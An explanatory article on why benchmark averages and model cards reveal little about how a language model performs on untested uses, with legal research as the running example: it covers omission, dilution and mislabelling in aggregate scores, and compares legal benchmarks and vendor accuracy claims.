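# Why benchmark averages and model cards miss untested uses of language models, such as legal research

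## What benchmark scores and model cards report

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests it on a range of tasks and publishes the scores in a model card, a document that states what the model is for, how the developer tested it and what its limits are. Users can then ask the model for anything, including work that nobody has tested it on.

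Suppose a developer tests a model on haiku and reports in the model card that it writes an acceptable one 99 times in 100. A lawyer sees the 99%, assumes the model is reliable, and asks it for precedents to cite in a brief. A major developer's model card would contain far more than this, but the lawyer's behavior is more realistic. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two recorded incidents in which lawyers filed briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. According to *DICE* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate language models, users often rely on benchmark performance to decide which model suits their purpose, or whether to use one at all.

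Everything on the haiku card is true. The problem is what the 99% describes, which depends on how an evaluator produces such a number.

### From a test item to a line in a card

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to measure a model or compare several. A haiku benchmark might have 1,000 prompts, each asking for a poem on a different subject, and a rule that a poem passes if it stays on the subject and has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. If a model passes 990 of them, it scores 99%. This is an aggregate score, a single number that averages results over many items, topics or benchmarks. It doesn't show which ten poems failed, or whether all ten were on winter subjects.

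Real developers run dozens of benchmarks, called an evaluation suite, and report the results together. Task coverage is the range of tasks, topics and conditions that the suite tests. The imaginary card's suite has one benchmark, which covers only haiku.

In 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, published the Legal Agent Benchmark. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran it on Claude Sonnet 5 and described the test in that model's *System Card* (2026). Each task consists of a folder of files from a client matter (emails, spreadsheets, firm templates) and a terse request like one a partner would send to an associate. The model uses the files to produce the requested document. A language model acting as judge then passes or fails the document on each of a list of criteria written by experts. The median task has 56 criteria, and the number ranges from 23 to 194.

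Harvey's scoring rule counts a task as a success only if the model meets every criterion, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks that succeed. Anthropic excluded 16 of the 1,251 tasks because of defective data and averaged five runs over the other 1,235. Claude Sonnet 5 had an all-pass rate of 8.92% and met, on average, 88.26% of the criteria. Both numbers come from the same answers, but each alone would give a reader a very different impression of the model. The two measures can also rank models differently. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 met slightly more of the criteria (88.48%) but completed fewer of the tasks (8.00%).

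If the model met each criterion with a probability of 88.26%, independently of the others, it would complete a task with 23 criteria about 5.7% of the time (0.8826 to the 23rd power) and a task with 56 criteria about 0.1% of the time. The actual completion rate of 8.92% is higher than the rate expected for even the shortest list of criteria, so the misses must be concentrated in some tasks, while others have none. The benchmark spans 24 practice areas, and a lawyer who works in one of them can't tell from either average where the misses are concentrated.

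Earlier sections of the card give even less detail about the score. The summary table lists only 8.9. It omits the 88.26% and the fact that Anthropic used its own reimplementation of the test with a smaller set of tools, both of which appear some 18 pages later. The executive summary contains no legal score, only a statement that Claude Sonnet 5 shows clear gains over its predecessor in several areas, including "professional-task performance".

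Averages can be even broader. On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages with short summaries of each model, Anthropic (2026) reports a capability index that combines many tests into one number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. The index is a reasonable way to show that Opus is somewhat stronger across the whole mix of tests, but it doesn't show how well either model handles legal precedents.

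### What a model card was meant to contain

Model cards were originally much shorter than they are now. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers, proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to every model they release. It illustrated the idea with two narrow models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

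In a model card's "intended use" section, the developer lists the intended uses and users, along with uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings tells users not to run a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A card for a haiku-writing model could likewise say "not for legal research", and a lawyer reading the card would find the warning within a page or two.

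The quantitative analyses were supposed to break results down by subgroup, because a model with a good average can still fail for a particular group. Mitchell and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and who later showed with collaborators that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. They also wanted results for combinations of groups, and use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so counting women and Black employees separately could not show whether the company discriminated against Black women.

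Developers adopted model cards more readily than they broke down their evaluation results. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 model cards and found that their evaluation sections usually give aggregate metrics over complete test sets. Short model cards are still used for narrow tools. Free Law Project's *Model Card Template*, meant for tools such as a case-law summarizer or a classifier of court docket entries, starts with what the model does, who should use it, and its scope and limitations.

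For the most capable general models, developers now write something closer to a book, often under the name "system card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas:

- catastrophic risks, under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy
- cyber capabilities
- safeguards against harmful requests
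- safety when the model acts through software tools
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- the possible welfare of the model itself
- capabilities

The capabilities part takes up about 40 of those pages, with benchmarks for coding, mathematics, web search, images, professional work, health care, languages and the life sciences. Harvey's legal benchmark has a section in that part but no row in the summary table, although it had two rows in the summary table of the June card for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who compared only the two tables might think that Anthropic had stopped testing legal work.

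Intended use gets much less space. The system card refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk ones. On the Transparency Hub, each model's "Acceptable Uses" entry is a link to the same policy. The model's purpose is described in about a sentence. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, is "strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks", along with fixing bugs and producing polished documents. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) argue in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that such cards lack use cases. A lawyer can't learn from a usage policy how well a model does legal research, since a developer can permit a use without having measured the model's performance on it.

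Some developers warn against reading too much into tests that find no failures. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI was writing about tests for misbehavior, but the warning applies at least as well to settings where nobody has looked for failures.

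### Two meanings of "off-distribution"

In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" or "off-distribution" usually means unlike the training data, the text the model learned from. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, uses the term in this sense and gives reasons to expect trouble with legal text, which has idiosyncratic terms, foreign expressions, and long sentences with unusual syntax. A model that learned mostly from other kinds of writing may handle these badly.

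The term can also mean unlike the evaluation data, which is different from being unlike the training data. If the haiku model had millions of court opinions in its training data, legal text would be well inside its training distribution, but its skill at legal research would still be unknown because its developer tested only haiku. By contrast, practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law for *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), using novel fact patterns to make it harder for a model to answer from memory. Those questions are deliberately unlike anything in the training data, but a score on them is direct evidence about questions of that kind.

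An outsider can usually compare a use of a language model only with the evaluation data, not the training data. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5 as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Outsiders can't tell from this description how much case law the mix includes or which courts it came from. The model card does name the benchmarks and, for most of them, describes the items. So for someone deciding whether to trust a published score, a use is off-distribution if it is unlike the items in the evaluation suite, whether or not the model saw similar material in training.

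### The steps of legal research

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question, checking that it is still in force, and stating and citing it correctly. Drozdov and colleagues stress that a single missing authority (a source of law, such as a statute or court decision), stale citation or wrong conclusion can make an otherwise plausible answer unusable. The work has five steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

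1. **Frame the question.** The researcher turns a client's story into a question that the law of a particular place can answer. The typical error is to answer a neighboring question. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, one question was whether a certain statute applied to determine validity. Models instead stated which law governed the validity of the arbitration agreement, which was related and beside the point.
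2. **Find authority.** The researcher looks for the statutes and decisions that control the answer. A model can miss the controlling one, or it can invent one. References to incorrect or non-existent laws and decisions were among the most frequent failures in *LEXam*.
3. **Check that it is still good law.** Legislatures repeal statutes and higher courts overrule decisions. For forty years US federal courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*; the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024. An answer that relies on *Chevron* today cites a real case, describes it accurately, and is wrong.
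4. **Read it correctly.** The researcher has to work out what the source holds, including its exceptions, and reconcile it with other sources that seem to conflict. Here the error is a misstatement. The *LEXam* researchers found models paraphrasing statutory provisions inaccurately and so misinterpreting the law.
5. **Cite it.** The citation must lead to a real source, and the source must support the sentence in front of it. Drozdov and colleagues treat this as part of being right: one invalid link among the cited sources fails the entire answer.

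A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. In legal research, the term covers both citing an invented authority and citing a real one for something it does not say.

The haiku test involves none of this work. The prompt is already the whole question, so the model doesn't have to frame one, and it has no sources to find, check for being out of date, interpret or cite. Both tasks do require fluent writing and following an instruction. But the lawyer worries most about invented material, which is acceptable in a haiku. No judge would mark a poem down because the pond it describes doesn't exist. A model could therefore pass all 1,000 prompts and still invent every case it cites in legal research.

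Harvey's benchmark is much closer to a lawyer's daily work, but its tasks still don't cover all five steps. The model gets a closed set of documents, whereas open legal research, as Drozdov and colleagues point out, requires it to find and validate authority across all of US law. In Anthropic's run, the model had a command line and a Python tool but no case-law search to check whether a higher court had overruled a decision.

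## Why a high average says little about a task that was never tested

The haiku model's 99% and the lawyer's chance of getting a real precedent from it are both averages, but over different tasks. A little algebra shows how far apart they can be.

### Two averages with different weights

Suppose a model has a success rate for each kind of task: p₁ for writing haiku, p₂ for summarizing emails, p₃ for finding precedents, and so on. An evaluator who runs a suite of benchmarks gives each kind of task a weight, w, which is its share of the total score. The weights add up to 1, and the reported score is

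S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A user has a mix of tasks too. If q₁ is the share of the user's requests that ask for haiku, q₂ the share that ask for email summaries, and so on, then the user's own success rate is

U = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Both lines use the same success rates, assuming the test items are about as hard as the user's requests, but they use different weights. On the haiku card, haiku has a weight of 1 and every other task has a weight of 0. A lawyer who wants only precedents puts all the weight on precedents. If a task has a weight of 0 in the test, its success rate doesn't affect S, so a model that scores 99% could have any success rate on precedents from 0% to 100%.

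Most people use a model for a mixture of tested and untested work. Suppose the tested tasks make up 80% of someone's requests, and the model succeeds on 95% of those. They contribute 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 to the overall success rate. The other 20% of requests contribute nothing if the model always fails on them, and 0.20 if it always succeeds. The overall success rate is therefore between 76% and 96%.

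The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the work is untested. If the developer improved the model until it succeeded on 99% of the tested tasks, the range would rise to between 79.2% and 99.2%, but it would still be 20 points wide. A capable model will rarely be at the bottom of such a range, and there may be good reasons to expect it near the top, but those reasons have to come from something other than S.

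A benchmark average can mislead a user about a particular task for any of three reasons. The benchmark may leave the task out (omission), other tasks may outweigh it in the average (dilution), or a test named after the task may measure something else (mislabelling).

### Omission, and why more haiku don't help

A task that a benchmark omits has zero weight in the average (w = 0). *There is no free benchmark*, an article on testing legal AI by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, points out that a benchmark can inform people only about the tasks it includes. A benchmark that tests only summarization, for instance, may not show whether a tool can verify a case's value as precedent. Omissions are easy to overlook because a list of scores has no row for them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten common benchmarks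 with the concepts that a small open model represents internally, and found 314 concepts, some of them legal, that were missing from all ten.

Someone who distrusts a score may ask for a bigger test. With 1,000 haiku prompts and 990 passes, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. With 100,000 prompts and the same pass rate, it shrinks to about 0.06 points. The evaluator now knows the model's success rate on haiku very precisely. But the success rate on precedents never entered the calculation, so the lawyer knows exactly as much as before. The danger is that 99.00% ± 0.06 looks like a more trustworthy number, and for the lawyer's purpose it isn't. (Many benchmarks come without any such margin. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare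 results.)

Adding items of the same kind helps only up to a point, even in much more varied tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. The paper examines how reliably such benchmarks rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models.

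Hardy and colleagues' formula divides the noise from the choice of tasks by the number of tasks, and the noise from the choice of scaffold by the number of scaffolds, so adding tasks doesn't reduce the scaffold noise. Given the few scaffolds in the data, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.097. When the goal was to rank models across diverse work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This favors using more varied benchmarks over adding similar tasks. But Hardy and colleagues note that a result that carries over to new benchmark-like tasks doesn't establish that the benchmark represents all real-world uses.

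### Dilution

Dilution occurs when a task is in the test but has too little weight to affect the average much. Suppose a model averages 92 on twenty tasks and the evaluator adds a twenty-first, on which it scores 40. The new average is (20 × 92 + 40) / 21, or 89.5. A drop of two and a half points looks like an ordinary difference between two good models. Even a score of zero on the added task would have left the average at 87.6.

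It's also possible to work backwards from an average to the worst result it could contain. If every other task went perfectly, the success rate on task i would be

pᵢ = 1 − (1 − S) / wᵢ

If a model scores 95% overall, it must have succeeded on at least 50% of the items in any task that makes up 10% of the test. If a task makes up 5% of the test or less, the model could have failed every item in it. So even for a tested task, the overall score guarantees some success only if the task's share of the test is larger than the gap between the score and 100%.

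A benchmark average can hide large differences between topics. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and gave it worked examples matched to the skill each problem required. It scored 53.88% overall, but 74.28% in pre-algebra, 73.12% in algebra, 33.70% in precalculus and 27.02% in intermediate algebra. A student who relied on the overall score for help with intermediate algebra would have expected the model to be right about half the time, but it was wrong on nearly three-quarters of those problems. The plain mean of all seven topic scores is 51.3%, so the overall score must give more weight, on the whole, to the topics the model was better at. GPT-4 is several generations old and its scores are no guide to current models, but a benchmark average still depends on how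 its topics are weighted.

MATH comes with topic labels, so anyone with the individual results can split them by topic. Dilution is harder to deal with when nobody has labelled the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A stratum is a subgroup of test items that evaluators can score separately. Their best-known example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays.

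The measure in that study was AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray from a patient who has the condition than to a random X-ray from one who doesn't. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The pneumothorax model had an AUC of 0.87, matching the published result for the system it reproduced.

A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers labelled the X-rays by whether a drain was visible, the AUC was 0.94 for the cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. This means the model put 6 pairs in 100 in the wrong order when there was a drain and 23 in 100 when there wasn't. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had drains, so the overall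 AUC mostly reflected the easier group. The model had probably learned to rely partly on spotting the tube.

A doctor gains little from a model that detects pneumothorax in someone who is already being treated for it. Untreated cases matter far more to a doctor because they are the ones that can kill, but they made up only a fifth of the positive cases in the test. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports better performance on cases with drains in two X-ray datasets, with one comparison giving 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Guha and colleagues cite the original study in arguing that a legal research tool might need separate scores by question type or area of law.

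The same study also describes a model for detecting hip fractures that caught 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are presumably where radiologists most want help. Only 38 of the 643 cases were subtle fractures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found something similar in newer models that read images and answer in text. They asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covering seven findings, and the right answer was "yes" for exactly half. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). Their answers described what a collapsed lung would look like and then stated, without hedging, that it wasn't there.

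The averages gave some warning of that failure. The two models scored 53.4% and 51.8% overall on questions where a coin flip gets 50%, so nobody should have trusted them. The comparison between the two best models is better evidence against relying on averages, because a hospital that chose by overall accuracy would have picked the worse one for diagnosing pneumothorax. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, but detected 38% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu came second with 62.0% and detected 67%. Lingshu also did better on a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand, and it stayed ahead when the researchers also counted false alarms.

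### Mislabelling

A score can also measure a different ability from the one it is named for. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In the formula, a weight that the evaluator thinks belongs to one task's success rate actually belongs to another's.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

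One of the benchmarks was BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. Across the 53 models, the correlation between BBQ accuracy and scores on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation between BBQ accuracy and scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. A reader who finds it in a model card will assume the model was tested for bias, though the score may instead reflect reasoning ability.

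This evidence isn't conclusive. The bias benchmarks often agreed poorly with one another, so one of them could easily agree better with something else. "Bias" may also cover several different things that don't necessarily correlate, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the BBQ items make the reasoning explanation plausible, and the same method gave no reason to doubt the label of OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. OR-Bench agreed much better with other tests of over-refusal than with any test of capability.

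The format of a test can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues studied what made pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models alike. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or a language model acting as judge) predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests in which the models wrote free answers.

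Sometimes a test measures only an unrepresentative part of the right ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so an AIME score wouldn't predict how well a model does with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Most relied at least partly on simplified or invented tasks, which can be unrepresentative in the same way. The same problem arises when a legal benchmark tests reading or classification and a buyer takes the score as evidence of how well a model does legal research.

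Of the three faults, mislabelling is the hardest for an outsider to catch. A careful reader can notice that a model card has no row for legal research, and can ask for a breakdown of an average. But if the card has a row labelled "legal research" with a high score, the reader has to look at the test items to find out what they test.

### Can the missing score be predicted?

A good objection is that abilities tend to go together. A model that is strong at mathematics is usually also strong at coding and science questions. If a model has done well on forty benchmarks, its developer should have some idea of how it will do on a forty-first.

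Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how much a single number per model can explain. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks and fitted them to one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The formula has no separate terms for coding, mathematics or law. Even so, it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

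Those figures describe how well the formula fits scores that the researchers already had. For a harder test, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest with a method called BenchPress, which describes each model by its overall level and two numbers for its strengths. Half of the predictions were within about 4.6 points of the true score.

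The researchers also simulated a buyer looking at a new release. For each of 27 models, they predicted its other scores using only five of its own scores and data from models released earlier. The predictions were typically off by 4.83 points. The main pattern in the table was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it. A model with high scores across a large suite will therefore probably do better at legal research than a model with low scores, even if nobody has tested either of them on it. The worst-case range of 0% to 100% is too pessimistic for the high-scoring model.

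How much a high average narrows the range of likely scores on an untested task depends on what "untested" means. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a model's missing scores on benchmarks where other models already had scores, and they included only benchmarks with results from at least eight models. When nobody has built a test for a task, there are no results from other models to learn from. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the model's capability C is then known but the task's difficulty D is unknown, so the same model could score near 0% or near 100%, depending on D.

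A test on a similar topic is also an unreliable guide to how hard an untested task will be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for a benchmark got worse when they removed other benchmarks whose scores had closely tracked it, but removing all the benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference. The benchmarks that help with prediction are therefore those with similar past scores, and people can't identify them for a task that has no scores. Their table also leans heavily toward mathematics, coding, agent tasks and general knowledge, and they describe several specialized areas, such as robotics and speech, as untested. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that existing benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work.

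Some models also depart from the general pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Ho and colleagues' formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Developers train for some kinds of work more than others, and a single capability score can't reflect those differences.

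The typical error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applied a newer prediction method to the BenchPress table and used an error measure that gives large misses extra weight. With 15 of a model's scores revealed, the error was still 0.907, where 1 is roughly the normal spread of scores between models on a benchmark. An older method did worse, at 1.179, which was close to the error from guessing the average score every time. The typical error can be small while this measure is large if most predictions are close and a minority are far off, and someone interested in a single task doesn't know which kind of prediction they have.

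### Choosing a model and trusting it

General ability is most useful for deciding which of two models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that weren't tied.

Other researchers have found much weaker agreement between tests that look closely related. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ranked 23 open models on well-known tests of commonsense and then on eight tasks that should need it, such as working out what a character falsely believes or what an indirect request means. On average, a model moved six places between the two rankings. The commonsense scores predicted performance well on two of the eight tasks, and unevenly or poorly on the rest. Some of the movement is probably noise, since the smallest task had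 only 31 items, but noise would not explain why two tasks were so much more predictable than the others.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that a single factor explained 95% of the variation in a set of cybersecurity scores, which is about as strong as evidence for general ability gets. Yet two of the benchmarks, both of which tested models on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities, ranked the same ten models very differently. Excluding ties, only about 65 in 100 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The benchmarks used different rules for extracting and scoring answers, so part of the disagreement may not reflect ability.

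A lawyer can't learn how often a model is wrong from its rank, even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose three models score 95, 90 and 85 on a general suite, and 60, 55 and 50 at finding precedents. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and they still would be if the scores for precedents were 20, 15 and 10. In both cases, the model with the highest general score is also the best at finding precedents, but it makes so many errors that a lawyer would have to check everything it produces.

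Predicting the score itself gets closer to what the lawyer needs. Suppose there were good reason, in the earlier example, to expect a success rate between 60% and 90% on the untested 20% of the work. Overall success would then be between 88% and 94%, rather than between 76% and 96%. Test results from many similar models on that task can justify such an estimate, and a buyer could reasonably use it to decide which models to try.

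When errors have serious consequences, a prediction that misses by a few points is far off. Suppose BenchPress predicts that a model will get 95% of its citations right, and is off by the typical 4.6 points. The true figure could be 99.6% or 90.4%. A lawyer who cites ten cases in each brief would get one bad citation in every 25 briefs at the higher figure and about one in every brief at the lower.

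## Legal research: published scores compared with direct tests

A lawyer can look at legal tests instead of general averages. Several companies and universities publish them, but the results vary widely. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 88% on one legal test, 55% on another and 27% on a third. Its legal ability can't have changed that much within a few weeks, so the difference must come from the questions and the grading.

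### Reading a text that is already there

The 88% comes from LegalBench, which began in August 2022 with a public call for tasks. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) asked legal professionals for tasks that either had a practical use or tested a kind of reasoning that lawyers find interesting. They combined the contributions with existing datasets to make 162 tasks from 36 sources. Each task has at least 50 questions of the same form, with an average of 563.

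The questions are short. In one task, the model reads that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for real estate and services, then says which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. In another, it reads a contract clause and answers whether the clause gives one party a right to audit the other's books. In a third, it reads a forum post by someone on social services who has to hand over a year of bank records, and answers whether the post is about public benefits. Of the 162 tasks, 112 have two possible answers, 35 are multiple choice, 8 involve sorting texts into categories, and only 7 require the model to write its own answer.

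Measured against the five steps of legal research, LegalBench mostly tests reading. The researchers count 119 tasks that test the interpretation of a text the model already has, and 5 that test whether it knows a legal rule. The questions are always framed for the model. Two tasks involve citations. In one, the model supplies the citation for a legal quotation, and in the other it judges whether a given citation is right. Another task comes close to checking whether a case is still good law. The model reads one sentence from a court opinion and says whether it overrules an earlier case. A lawyer can easily recognize such a sentence, but it is hard to find out whether one exists among all the later decisions that might mention the case.

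In the LegalBench paper, Guha and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They left out long documents because most models at the time could take in only a few pages. They included only questions with an objectively correct answer, although lawyers often work on questions where reasonable people disagree. The tasks lean toward American law and contracts. Each one tests a single skill, whereas a lawyer has to apply several to the same facts.

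Current models do well on *LegalBench*. On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark's leaderboard at Vals AI, a US company that tests AI systems, with 88.56%. More than 50 models were within five points of it, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o was only about six points behind. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the questions. Vals AI gives the example of a question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, and an answer that led with Rule 5 was marked wrong, although both rules deal with notice.

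Harvey's BigLaw Bench is closer to the work lawyers charge for. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* describes tasks that the company's own attorneys designed to resemble billable work. One task is to list statements that US federal evidence law doesn't treat as hearsay and, separately, statements that it treats as hearsay but admits anyway. (Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that someone offers as proof of what it asserts.) Many early models mixed up the two lists or swapped them, but most current ones get them right. According to *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), scores rose from 60% for the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation to 90% for the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 generation.

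That is a lot of progress, but it doesn't cover finding the law. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) presents a research version of the test and describes it as Harvey's first benchmark to require a model to work from start to finish with more than documents. Harvey had previously measured search separately. So a lawyer who reads "90% on BigLaw Bench" learns that the model handles many legal tasks well, but learns little about whether it can find the controlling case.

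### Two claims of 94%

Paxton AI, which sells legal research software, has advertised two easily confused results of about 94%. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues quote the headline of one announcement ("94%+ accuracy") and describe the test behind the other.

Paxton AI reported 94% accuracy for its citator, a tool that shows whether later cases have overruled or questioned a decision. The task was to tell whether a case had been overruled, and the test had 2,400 examples. Guha and colleagues point out that this dataset is so easy that a "bag-of-words" model, which considers which words appear but not their order, gets nearly all of it right. This makes sense because judges who explicitly overrule a case usually use a word like "overrule".

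Paxton AI also tested the citator on cases that attorneys had reviewed, and it scored 86%. It caught 83% of the cases that called for caution, a number that matters much more than the 94% to a lawyer deciding whether to rely on a precedent. Citators with human editors aren't perfect either. Paxton AI cites a study of 357 citations that at least one of three established citators had marked as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of them.

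The "94%+" headline comes from a different test, the Stanford Legal Hallucination Benchmark. Paxton AI ran its tool on 200 questions from each of eight tasks, such as whether a case exists, which court heard it and who wrote the majority opinion. The average accuracy was 93.82%, slightly below the headline, and it excludes every question the tool declined to answer. There is a case for this, because a lawyer would much rather get no answer than an invented one. But over all 1,600 questions, the tool gave a correct answer 83.3% of the time, a false one 5.3% of the time and no answer 11.4% of the time.

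Paxton AI also dropped three of the eleven tasks in the published data. One of them asked in which year a case had been overruled, and the company said it dropped this task because the dataset didn't match the company's own records. It kept the companion task, trick questions about cases that no court has overruled, and got 97% of those right. A tool that replied "it hasn't been overruled" to everything would get 100% on the trick questions but fail every question in the dropped task. Readers can work this out from the table and explanations that the company published under the headline.

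### Hallucinations in chatbots and research tools

The hallucination benchmark grew out of a 2024 study of general-purpose chatbots by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that those chatbots hallucinated on average on 58% to 82% of legal queries. The chatbots had to answer from memory, which is a poor way to do legal research.

Legal publishers' fix for hallucinations was retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first searches a legal database for relevant documents, then passes them to a language model with the user's question, so the model can answer from the documents. One Thomson Reuters executive said that this cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Other vendors advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

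Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries to test three commercial research tools and GPT-4. They preregistered the dataset, putting it on record before they collected results, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

The commercial tools did better than GPT-4 but hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, was accurate on 65% of them. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries. Its lower hallucination rate is less impressive because a tool that often fails to answer has fewer chances to give false information.

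Some of the errors show why a database isn't enough. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case that set the standard is real and closely resembles the question, so a search based on similar wording can easily find it, but a document's relevance in law also depends on its date, its court and any special conditions. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken belief about Justice Ginsburg's position in the decision that legalized same-sex marriage, and added more false information.

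LexisNexis responded in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it had never promised perfection, only that all *linked* citations were free of hallucinations. That is a much narrower promise than many lawyers would have taken from the advertising, since a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. Thomson Reuters responded to the 33% figure by saying that its internal tests had found an error rate of 10%, which, according to Guha and colleagues, it had never published before.

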